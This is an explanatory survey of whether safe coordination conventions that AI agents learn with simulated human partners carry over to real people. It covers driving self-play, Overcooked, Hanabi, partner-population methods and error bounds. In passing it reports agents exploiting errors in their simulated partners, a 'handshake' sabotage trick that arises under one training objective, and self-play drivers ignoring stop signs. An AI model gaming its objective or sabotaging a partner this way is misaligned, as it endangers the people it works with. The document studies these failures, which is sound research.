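# Does safe behavior learned with simulated human partners transfer to real people?

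## Simulated partners, real partners and safe conventions

Many AI agents have to act alongside people on the road, in shared workspaces, or as assistants that carry out requests. Developers often train or test these agents with simulated partners (also called human proxies), which are programs that stand in for people. Safe habits learned this way may not carry over to real people. Suppose a driving agent practices at a junction where the simulated driver on the other road nearly always gives way. Going first saves time and almost never causes a crash, so training strengthens that habit. The agent then meets a human driver who does not give way, and the two cars collide. The agent had adapted well to its simulated partner, but that partner did not behave enough like a real person.

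*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies (rules that map what an agent observes to what it does) for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies learned by driving among copies of themselves, with no human driving data. In simulation, they got through intersections without collisions, but they disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. No human drivers took part, so the study shows that these habits can form in self-play but not how they would affect real people.

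Developers still have good reasons to simulate people, and the most obvious is speed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that recent driving simulators run at hundreds of thousands of steps per second or more. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained simulated drivers for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or roughly 300 years of driving. Human data takes far longer to collect. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used about 16 recorded human games for each version of a cooking task.

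Simulated partners also cost less. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) describes tests on simulated users as cheap and repeatable, and human testing as slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. For personal assistants, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) adds that long records of real users raise privacy problems. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), researchers studying programming assistants can either pay for human studies that do not scale or leave the person out, and most have done the latter.

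The remaining reason to use simulated partners is danger. An agent at the start of reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) acts more or less at random and learns that collisions are bad by having them, so no person should be the other driver at that stage. But *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) states that purely simulated training overfits to artificial conventions and fails with real people.

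### The task and its score

Take a cooperative task with two players, an agent and a partner. At each time step $t$ the task is in some state $s_t$, for instance the positions and speeds of two cars. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the partner chooses $b_t$. Together with the state, and perhaps some chance, these determine the next state. Both players then receive the same reward $r_t$. Each player's policy gives the probability of every available action in every situation, and where a player sees only part of the state, the policy works from the history of what that player has seen and done. The expected return is

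$$S(\text{agent}, \text{partner}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the average total reward over many plays, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight.

The score $S$ depends on both the agent and its partner. Training with a simulated partner $P$ searches for a best response to $P$, the policy that maximizes $S(\text{agent}, P)$. In use, the partner is a real person $H$, so the score that matters is $S(\text{agent}, H)$. The transfer gap is the difference between these two scores on the same task. A person may also steer the task into states that never came up in training, a mismatch between training and use called distribution shift.

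The shared reward is a simplification because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes, two people rarely want exactly the same thing. But the assumption is nearly true of two vehicles on one road, because a crash would harm both far more than risky overtaking could benefit either.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence on cooperation between people and trained agents comes from two games. One is Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen, which Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and serve it, which earns both players 20 points. A cook can step in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front. Some of the five layouts are so cramped that the cooks block each other, and in one layout neither cook can serve a dish alone.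 Bumping into a partner only delays the cooks, so the usual score measures performance, not safety.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per color in rising order. On each turn a player does one of these things:

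- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one color or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight shared information tokens;
- discards a card, which wins a token back;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

A perfect game of Hanabi scores 25. Hints are too scarce to identify every card the team needs, so good players also infer meaning from a teammate's choice of hint. Losing all three lives ends the game. The team then scores zero under the published rules, though many researchers count the cards already played instead. These lives are the closest thing in either game to a shared safety margin.

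### Partners the agent has never met

Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself as partners. It has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, so it was natural to try it for cooperation, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not extend to cooperation with people. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the human's mistakes. In their small example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the two players share a reward, the same assumption can hurt both players. The agent expects 8 points, but the human does something else and both get 1.

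*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an even simpler failure. Two strangers must each pick one of ten levers without talking. If they pick the same lever, they earn 1 point, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers and earn the full point in training. An agent from a separate training run has probably settled on a different lever, so the two earn nothing when paired. A player who takes into account that their partner is a stranger picks the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. Testing agents from separate training runs with each other is called cross-play. Hu and colleagues treat it as an easy first check, because they reason that an agent that cannot work with others trained the same way is unlikely to work with people.

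This is part of an older, wider problem called ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with teammates it has not trained with and could not agree a plan with beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduces the problem with a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several bystanders want to help but share no language and do not know who has a phone or who knows first aid. The paper calls for agents that can cope with such situations and proposes a test for them. The test removes one member at random from a competent team, puts each candidate agent in the empty place, and compares the team's scores over many tasks. The score can be time taken, goals scored or any other measure of success, but the test does not record harm separately.

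In zero-shot coordination, a term that Hu and colleagues introduced, the agent has to coordinate well with a new partner from the first encounter, with no further training, whereas work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its teammates as it goes. The original version was easier in one respect, because it assumed that the new partner had also prepared for meeting strangers, which human partners have not done. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, later proved that the method of Hu and colleagues does not fully solve the problem as originally posed, and argued that the formal problem does not capture the aim behind it. The term is now commonly used for first encounters with people as well.

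### Conventions and safety-relevant conventions

What the lever-pullers lack is a convention. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
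- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would prefer all to follow, on the same proviso.

Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these things, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The usual example of a convention is driving on the right. Driving on the left would work equally well, but either is dangerous for a driver when everyone else drives on the other side.

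A trained policy hardly has common knowledge of anything, so AI researchers use the word "convention" more loosely. Tyler Burge gave some philosophical support for this when he argued, against Lewis, that the arbitrariness of a convention lies in the situation and not in the participants' minds. Here, a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works because both sides expect it. An agent "expects" its partner's part only in the sense that its policy does well if the partner plays that part. At the junction, it would work for either the agent or the other car to go first. The agent learned one of these conventions in training, which the human driver took no part in.

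Most broken conventions are just annoying, as when two cooks favor different pots and serve fewer soups. A convention is safety-relevant when its failure causes harm or loss of human control, not just a lower score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example in which one language model learned the US practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another learned an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Each practice is safe among drivers who share it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment measured something close to a safety outcome, but it paired models with each other, not with people.

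Research on teamwork was slow to separate the two kinds of failure. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019) wrote that nobody had yet examined whether ad hoc teamwork methods were safe, meaning that they keep agents from finishing a task in socially unacceptable ways. They proposed giving the human teammate a separate channel for marking an action as unacceptable, even if it is effective. They excluded actions that cause real harm, which they thought should be forbidden outright.

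Six kinds of safety-relevant convention come up across games, roads and software:

- Yielding and keeping distance. In one Overcooked layout, self-play agents expected traffic to circulate in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. More caution is not always the cure: Distelzweig and colleagues found that a simulated driver tuned to be cautious crashed slightly more often than a normal one, and they suspect that its hesitation provoked conflicts.
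- Not spending shared safety margins. A gap between cars protects both drivers, and Hanabi's three lives belong to the whole team. An agent can use up such a reserve on the assumption that its partner will not need it.
- Stopping where a rule requires it. If the simulated traffic always makes room, running a stop sign costs nothing in training.
- Asking for missing information. Told to delete "the old folder" when there are two, an assistant should ask which one. A simulated user who always gives complete instructions never makes asking worthwhile.
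- Giving warnings that are understood. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately guess. A warning in a private code like this one is no warning to a person.
- Accepting correction. When a person says stop, takes the wheel or reverses a decision, the agent should let the correction stand. How well an agent learns this depends on how its simulated people gave corrections, and on whether they gave any.

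### Score, safety and ranking

Whether safe behavior transfers involves three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the score transfers, that is, whether $S(\text{agent}, H)$ is close to $S(\text{agent}, P)$. Researchers often test first with a held-out proxy, a simulated partner not used in training. The proxy score can be too high or too low, because most proxies don't adapt to the agent as people do. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents scored lower than agents trained with a model of human play, but the difference was smaller with real people than with the proxy. They guessed that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them. A small gap in score may therefore mean that the person adapted to the agent.

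Whether the safety rate transfers is a separate question. It depends on how $C(\text{agent}, P)$ compares with $C(\text{agent}, H)$, where $C(\text{agent}, \text{partner})$ is the average number of safety failures per episode, such as collisions or ignored stop commands. An average score can hide a large change in rare failures. If crashes go from one trip in a thousand to one in a hundred, there are ten times as many crashes, but the share of trips without a crash only falls from 99.9% to 99%. Distelzweig and colleagues saw a milder version of this with two kinds of simulated traffic. On 1,000 difficult scenes, their self-play driver scored 59.5 out of 100 among other self-play cars and 46.7 among cars that followed a standard rule-based model. Its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times higher with the rule-based cars, and more training did not close that gap. The score fell by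 only about a fifth, even though any scene with an at-fault collision scores zero.

Hu and colleagues reported both the average score and how often the team lost when people played Hanabi with bots, so the two can be separated here too. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points under lenient scoring with the better of two bots, and lost all three lives in 45% of games.

The last question is whether an agent that beats another with simulated partners also beats it with people. For a developer who only has to choose between candidates, this can matter more than the size of any gap between simulated and real scores, because a simulator that overrates every agent equally still ranks them correctly. However, the order can change, and the safest agent need not be the top scorer. Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid driver that hands control to the self-play policy only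 when a rule-based planner finds no acceptable move. On the difficult scenes, the plain self-play driver scored about the same as the hybrid in self-play traffic (59.5 against 59.4), but the hybrid scored higher in each of the seven other kinds of traffic. A developer who tested only in self-play traffic would have seen no reason to prefer the hybrid.

All eight kinds of traffic were simulated or recorded, so the result isn't direct evidence of how agents would rank with live human drivers. A direct comparison needs to test the same agents on the same task with both simulated and human partners. Simmons and colleagues have designed a human study along these lines to measure how well agents' ranking in cross-play predicts their ranking with real people.

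## How simulated partners are built and used in training

To avoid the accident at the junction, a developer needs simulated drivers who don't all give way. Most methods for supplying varied partners share one training pipeline:

1. **Obtain partners.** The developer trains programs to copy recorded people, or trains a population of agents without human data.
2. **Freeze them.** The partners stop learning. As Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, explain, the agent must then adapt to its partners and cannot expect them to adapt to it.
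3. **Train the agent as a best response.** Each training game pairs the agent with a partner $P$ drawn from the set $\mathcal{P}$. The partner's moves count as part of the environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy $\pi$ to maximize the average score, $\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{P}}[S(\pi, P)]$.
4. **Select a checkpoint.** Training produces many saved versions of the agent, called checkpoints. The developer keeps one that does well with held-out proxies.
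5. **Deploy.** The agent meets real people and learns nothing further, though an agent with a memory of the game so far can still adjust to the person during play.

A method that trains agents without human data can still use human data to select among them. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents only with other agents, but they chose which ones to test on people by pairing them with three kinds of held-out partner: a program that copied human play, self-play agents from separate training runs, and untrained agents that acted at random. They scored the agents by the number of soups delivered. This score favors an agent that blocks its partner less often only if the pair also delivers more soups. The same is true of the other Overcooked methods below, which all train for the game score and have no separate measure of harm.

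### Copies of recorded people

Behavior cloning treats human play as a prediction exercise. The data $D$ consists of pairs $(s, b)$, where $s$ is a situation and $b$ is what the recorded person did in it. Training adjusts the clone's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,b) \in D} \log P_\theta(b \mid s),$$

where $P_\theta(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the clone gives to the person's actual choice. A choice to which the clone gave a 50% chance adds 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6.

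Carroll and colleagues used roughly 16 games per kitchen layout, or between 12 and 17 after discarding unusable ones. They split these into two groups, one for the clone that served as a training partner and one for the held-out proxy, so each clone learned from only six to nine games of about 1,200 steps. Because they had so little data, they described each situation to the clone with 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. Their best agents started training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone.

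Some clones got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into the other cook, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. The clones probably got stuck because cloning corrects errors only in situations that people were recorded in. One small mistake can put a clone in a situation no recorded player reached, where it has little data to predict from. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such weaknesses. The clones also played much worse than people in two of the five layouts, and Strouse and colleagues, who cloned five games per layout, had trouble with the same two. An agent trained with a poor clone learns wrong expectations about how a person will act.

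The choice of data also matters for safety. Carroll and colleagues removed games in which two people together scored less than roughly what one could score alone. That makes sense for modeling competent play, but it also removes the confused or inattentive players who probably test safe habits hardest.

Unlike people, a clone also never adapts to the agent during a game, so an agent trained with one cannot learn to take advantage of people's adjustments. This lowers the agent's score somewhat but may help safety, because the agent has had no chance to learn to depend on people working around it.

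### Populations trained without human data

In Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse and colleagues varied the simulated partners by random seed and stage of training. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the chance events of training. They kept three checkpoints of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end of training. The 32 training runs thus produced 96 frozen partners.

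Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet head-on. At the junction, some simulated drivers would go first and others would wait. Partners taken from different checkpoints differ in skill. Without the earlier checkpoints, the agent's deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with the human clone and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. These figures measure performance with simulated partners. An untrained network is also a crude stand-in for a human beginner, who makes mistakes but knows that a pot is for cooking.

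Seeds leave the variety of conventions to luck. The Maximum Entropy Population of Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, rewards it directly. If $\bar\pi$ is the average policy of the whole population, each partner trains on the reward

$$R(s,a) - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

An action that the population rarely takes in a situation earns a larger bonus, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that bonus relative to the reward for soup. The cooks trained this way followed less predictable routines, and one put an onion down in a random spot. The agent then practices more often with the partners it scores worst with, because if all partners were sampled equally often, it could raise its average score by exploiting the easy ones and neglecting the rest.

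This bonus grows when partners differ from one another, but it also grows when each partner simply acts more randomly. Subtracting each partner's own randomness gives a better measure of variety. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, applied such a measure to populations of eight partners, with zero meaning that all partners act alike. Averaged over five kitchens, the Maximum Entropy Population scored 0.336, barely above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309. In one kitchen, two of the partners in the Maximum Entropy Population were almost identical.

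Even a real difference in actions may not matter to a teammate. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot are perfectly compatible. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count two conventions as different when players from each do badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, builds a set of conventions one at a time. The loss for a new convention $\pi_n$ is

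$$L(\pi_n) = -S(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha\, S(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta\, S_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention with which it is most compatible. The first term rewards a high score in self-play. The second penalizes a high score with the earlier convention. With only these two terms, agents can cheat by means of a "handshake". A cook puts a plate in an odd place, and if the partner doesn't pick it up as a copy would, the cook sabotages the game. The two conventions then look incompatible although they divide up the work in the same way.

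The last term, $S_M$, is the score in what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. The game opens with a random stretch of moves, some from self-play and some from play with the other convention, then switches to pure self-play without notice. A player can no longer tell from a failed handshake who its partner is, so sabotage lowers the score. In a small game where two players on a beam must land on the same spot, a player stepped off the beam in 16% of games with the earlier convention when $\beta$ was zero. This did not happen at any positive $\beta$ tested, but at $\beta = 1$ the new convention played exactly like the old one in 24% of games.

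Zhang and colleagues found that CoMeDi's partners were the most varied of those they measured, at 0.429. The method adds new ways of sharing the work but not weaker players, because each convention is trained to score as high as it can with a copy of itself. Sarkar and colleagues trained the final agent to imitate all the conventions in the set while still playing well with itself, so it is not a plain best response.

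The partners in all of these populations are trained to score points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong when a person has a different goal. In one of its kitchens, the cooks could make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes were far away. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play population made onion soup. When an agent that had trained with this population was paired with a partner who fetched tomatoes, it added onions to the same pot and produced worthless soup.

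Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives each simulated partner a private reward,

$$R_w = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ records whether an event of type $i$ has just happened, such as serving a soup, and the weights $w_i$ are random. The partner learns to maximize its private reward alongside a second agent that still maximizes the game score. Yu and colleagues drop partners that cause much the same events as others, add the remaining ones to the population, and train the final agent with all of them.

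Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a stable choice, so in principle hidden rewards can produce a wide range of partners. But the proof doesn't cover people who change their strategy in response to the agent, and in practice the rewards can depend only on events the developer has listed. If pedestrians dislike being passed closely, a simulated pedestrian will reflect that only if close passes are on the list.

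### Generated partners

However varied a population is, it holds a limited number of partners. GAMMA, from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, learns a model that can produce new ones. The model has two parts. An encoder $q$ compresses a recorded game $\tau$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent variable, which is meant to capture a player's style and skill. A decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action $b_t$ from $z$ and from the player's own history up to that moment, $h_t$. Training maximizes

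$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)} \sum_t \log p(b_t \mid z, h_t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is behavior cloning, but with $z$ added so that one model can imitate many different players instead of blending them into one. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the values of $z$ close to a standard bell curve. This lets a developer draw new values from that curve and get usable players. $\beta$ sets how strictly the values are kept close to the curve.

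For each training game, the developer then samples a new $z$, and the decoder plays the partner in that style until the game ends. The agent learns to maximize its average score across these partners. The recorded games can come from people or from a simulated population. If only a few human games are available, the developer can train the model on simulated games, encode the human ones, and sample $z$ mostly from the region where their encodings fall.

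Liang and colleagues argue that intermediate values of $z$ fill the gaps between recorded styles and so come closer to covering what people do. This is plausible for skill, since a partner halfway between a beginner and an expert is an average player. It's less obvious for conventions, because halfway between a driver who always yields and one who never does could be a driver who hesitates in the middle of the junction.

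Random draws will also spend a lot of training on partners that the agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add an adversary, a second learner that searches the model for difficult partners. If it simply looked for the lowest joint score, it would pick partners who can't cook at all. Their method, GOAT, uses regret instead:

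$$\mathrm{Regret}(P, \pi) = S(P, P) - S(\pi, P).$$

The regret is large when a partner does well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent, so the poor result comes from how the two work together. The adversary chooses $z$ to raise the regret, and the agent learns to lower it. As the agent improves with one kind of partner, the adversary switches to another.

To prevent sabotage, Chaudhary and colleagues keep the decoder frozen, so the adversary can choose a style of play but cannot train the model to produce a new one. The model was trained only on games between cooperative agents. This design is sensible but not a guarantee, because the objective doesn't stop the adversary from choosing values of $z$ unlike any in the training games. The adversary is also unlikely to select some partners who matter for safety, such as a distracted partner who would do badly with anyone and therefore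 produces little regret.

### Varied environments

Another approach leaves the partner alone and changes the surroundings. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts, which might force self-play to find more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did so. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is self-play with a new environment $m$ in each game, and it maximizes

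$$J_{\mathrm{CEC}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[S(\pi, \pi; m)\big].$$

A generator keeps the walls of the five standard kitchens and scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters within them, producing up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable layouts. This method does not require building a population of partners.

Jha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a grid game in which two players must move to different goal squares, one above them and one below. In a fixed grid, self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from a training run that settled on the reverse. If the starting and goal squares change every game, no such rule works for long, and each player has to watch where the other is heading. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original grid, which was not part of their training. A player that always responded perfectly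 would have scored 0.955.

Zhang and colleagues found that training in varied environments doesn't remove all conventions. In their foraging game, two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as agents also trained with varied partners. Conventions also remained in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where self-play agents had kept colliding with people. When holding an onion in the same corner, some CEC-trained agents preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

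Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes use of those remaining differences. It trains six partners by CEC, freezes them together with their early, middle and late checkpoints, and then trains a new agent to maximize

$$J_{\mathrm{CECP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m,\,P}\big[S(\pi, P; m)\big],$$

the average over both environments and partners. Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety without good results. Zhang and colleagues added a second exercise, in which the agent must predict the next state of the game. Since the next state depends partly on the partner's move, good predictions require some anticipation of the partner, and agents trained without this exercise did clearly worse with unfamiliar partners. The partners themselves were about as varied as those of Fictitious Co-Play (0.299 against 0.309), and they too cared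 only about the score.

### Self-play anchored to human data

The remaining method keeps self-play but uses a little human data to steer it toward human conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to driving. The reward is $+1$ for reaching the destination and $-1$ for a collision or for leaving the road, so the training targets safety directly, unlike in the Overcooked methods. That reward alone still permits driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as every other car adapts.

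They first fit a behavior clone $P_{\mathrm{clone}}$ to recorded driving and freeze it. In their main experiments 30 minutes of driving was enough, in the form of 200 clips of nine seconds. The clone is never the agent's partner. Every car runs the same learning policy $\pi_\theta$, and the clone enters through a penalty in the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{clone}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

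$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy collects more reward. The KL term grows when the policy assigns low probability to actions the clone would be likely to take. It is averaged over the situations the policy itself reaches, so it also applies in ones the recorded drivers never encountered.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between reward and resemblance to the clone. When $\lambda$ is zero, the method is plain self-play, and the policy may settle on any convention that works among copies of itself. When $\lambda$ is very large, the policy reproduces the clone, including its mistakes. The clone trained on 30 minutes of data finished only 37% of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Cornelisse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.075, and their policies drove far better than the clones they were anchored to, while staying closer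 to human driving than plain self-play did.

The policy can learn from the anchor only the conventions of the people in the data. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the path of the recording car in each clip, which an expert drove, because those paths were the cleanest. The policy therefore learns how a careful professional drives, and it trains among copies of itself that are learning the same thing. Aggressive or distracted drivers don't appear as partners unless the policy happens to drive that way early in training.

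### The methods side by side

Every simulated partner here reacts to the agent in that its next move depends on the current situation, but few change their strategy as people do. The last column of the table shows how much each partner's strategy changes.

| Method | Human data needed for training | Source of variety | Can the partner change in response to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 12 to 17 games per kitchen, half of them for the held-out proxy | Randomness in one model of average play | No, it plays the same way throughout |
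| Fictitious Co-Play | None | Random seeds and earlier checkpoints | No further learning; memory allows some adjustment within a game |
| Maximum Entropy Population | None | Bonus for actions that are rare in the population | No, frozen after its own training |
| CoMeDi | None | Conventions that score badly with one another | No, frozen after its own training |
| Hidden-utility self-play | None | Random private rewards for game events | No, frozen after its own training |
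| GAMMA | Optional; simulated games also work | New style drawn for each game | Its moves depend on the game so far, but its style stays fixed |
| GOAT | None; its model learned from simulated games | Search for styles with high regret | Each partner's style is fixed, but the choice of partners follows the agent's weaknesses |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | None | New layout for each game | Yes, during training, but only as a copy of the agent |
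| Cross-Environment Co-Play | None | New layouts, seeds and checkpoints | No, frozen after its own training |
| Human-anchored self-play | About 30 minutes of driving | Different road scenes and the changing policy | Yes, during training, as a copy of the agent held near the human clone |

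## What theory says about carrying over to real people

A small game puts numbers on the junction accident. Each driver either goes or yields. If one goes and the other yields, traffic moves and both score 1. If both yield, they sit and wait, and score 0. If both go, they crash and score −10. When the other driver yields with probability $p$, the agent's two choices are worth on average

$$\text{go: } p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10, \qquad \text{yield: } 1 - p.$$

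Going is the better choice only if $11p - 10 > 1 - p$, which means $p > 11/12$, or about 92%.

Suppose a developer trains the agent with a simulated driver who yields 95% of the time. Going earns 0.45 and yielding earns 0.05, so the agent learns to go. Real drivers at this junction yield only 80% of the time. With them, crashes rise from 5% of encounters to 20%, and the value of going falls to −1.2. Yielding would have earned 0.2 with no crashes. The simulated yield rate was only 15 percentage points too high, but going is the better action only when drivers yield more than 92% of the time, so the agent learned the wrong action for real drivers.

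A heavier penalty for crashes gives some protection. If a crash loses 100 points, going safely earns 1, and yielding earns 0, then going scores higher on average only when the other driver yields more than 99% of the time, and the agent would learn to yield with the same simulated driver. But no penalty helps if the simulated driver always yields, because the agent never crashes in training and so never receives the penalty.

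### Four causes of failure

The 95% figure can be wrong, or stop being right, for four separate reasons:

- Missing human behaviors. Real drivers do things that no simulated partner does, such as rolling through the junction while looking at a phone. Some people may even be hostile. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly assumed full cooperation, and that an agent may need to treat a saboteur differently from a clumsy partner.
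- Arbitrary conventions. The agent and its simulated partners settled on one workable arrangement, say that the car from the left goes first, and local drivers use another.
- Exploitation of proxy errors. A clone built from a few recordings brakes hard whenever another car speeds up, so the agent learns to speed up.
- People changing in response to the agent. Drivers find out that the new cars always stop for them, and no longer bother to yield.

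Collecting more recordings makes it less likely that a behavior is missing from the data, but recordings can't show how drivers will act after months of sharing the road with the agent, because nobody has recorded that yet.

### How close a copy has to be

The obvious response is to build a more accurate proxy. A standard measure of accuracy is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By this measure, the simulated and real drivers at the junction are 0.15 apart. Suppose a much better proxy differs from the person by at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation of a game with $T$ steps. How much can the chance of a crash differ between the two?

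Imagine running two games side by side, one with the proxy and one with the person, with the same agent and the same dice for everything else. By the coupling lemma, a textbook result that *MINT* (2026) sets out, one can draw the proxy's action and the person's action together so that they match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As long as every pair of actions has matched, the two games are in the same state, and the next pair again matches with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. All $T$ pairs therefore match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. A crash can happen in one game and not in the other only if some pair did not match. So for any event $E$, whether a crash, a lost life or an ignored stop command,

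$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{proxy}}(E) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{person}}(E)\big| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) contains the same argument, applied to two versions of a learning agent.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 400$, or 40 seconds of driving at ten steps per second, the right-hand side is 0.98. Even if the agent never crashes with the proxy, the bound still allows it to crash with people in up to 98% of games. To get the difference down to one percentage point, the proxy would have to be within 0.000025 of the person at every step, meaning it could differ from the person on at most about one action in 40,000.

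The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the errors. If a person has a 1% chance at each step of walking in front of the car and the proxy never does so, the crash rates can differ by 0.98. Most differences between people and proxies are harmless, though, such as which side of the counter a cook walks around. A proxy that is off by 1% may therefore be fine or dangerous, depending on which behavior it gets wrong. A developer probably learns more from checking how often people yield at the junction than from measuring the proxy's overall accuracy.

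### Situations that the agent creates

The bound also needs $\varepsilon$ to hold wherever the agent and the person end up. Developers usually measure a clone's error on recordings of people playing with people, and the agent may lead its partner somewhere else. Let $\varepsilon(s)$ be the clone's error in situation $s$, $d_R(s)$ the share of time that recorded pairs spend there, and $d_A(s)$ the share of time that the agent and a person spend there. Then

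$$\sum_s d_A(s)\,\varepsilon(s) \;\le\; K \sum_s d_R(s)\,\varepsilon(s), \qquad K = \max_s \frac{d_A(s)}{d_R(s)}.$$

If a clone is perfect in 99% of the recorded play and completely wrong in the other 1%, its measured error is 1%. But if the agent spends half its time in the situations where the clone is wrong, the clone's error across the situations the agent encounters is 50%, so $K$ is 50.

Reinforcement learning often leads a policy into situations where the clone makes mistakes, because a mistake such as braking for every speeding car can raise the policy's score. The clone's mistakes also lead it into unfamiliar states, where it makes further errors. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that these errors accumulate over the course of the game.

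*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an error bound for behavior cloning in games. The bound is proportional to a ratio like $K$ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of recorded games. The ratio depends on the states that come up when a best response to the clone plays with the original expert, as happens when an agent trained with a clone meets a real person. If some of those states never occur in the recordings, the ratio is infinite. The paper proves that in this case any method that learns only from fixed recordings fails in some game, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of the rules.

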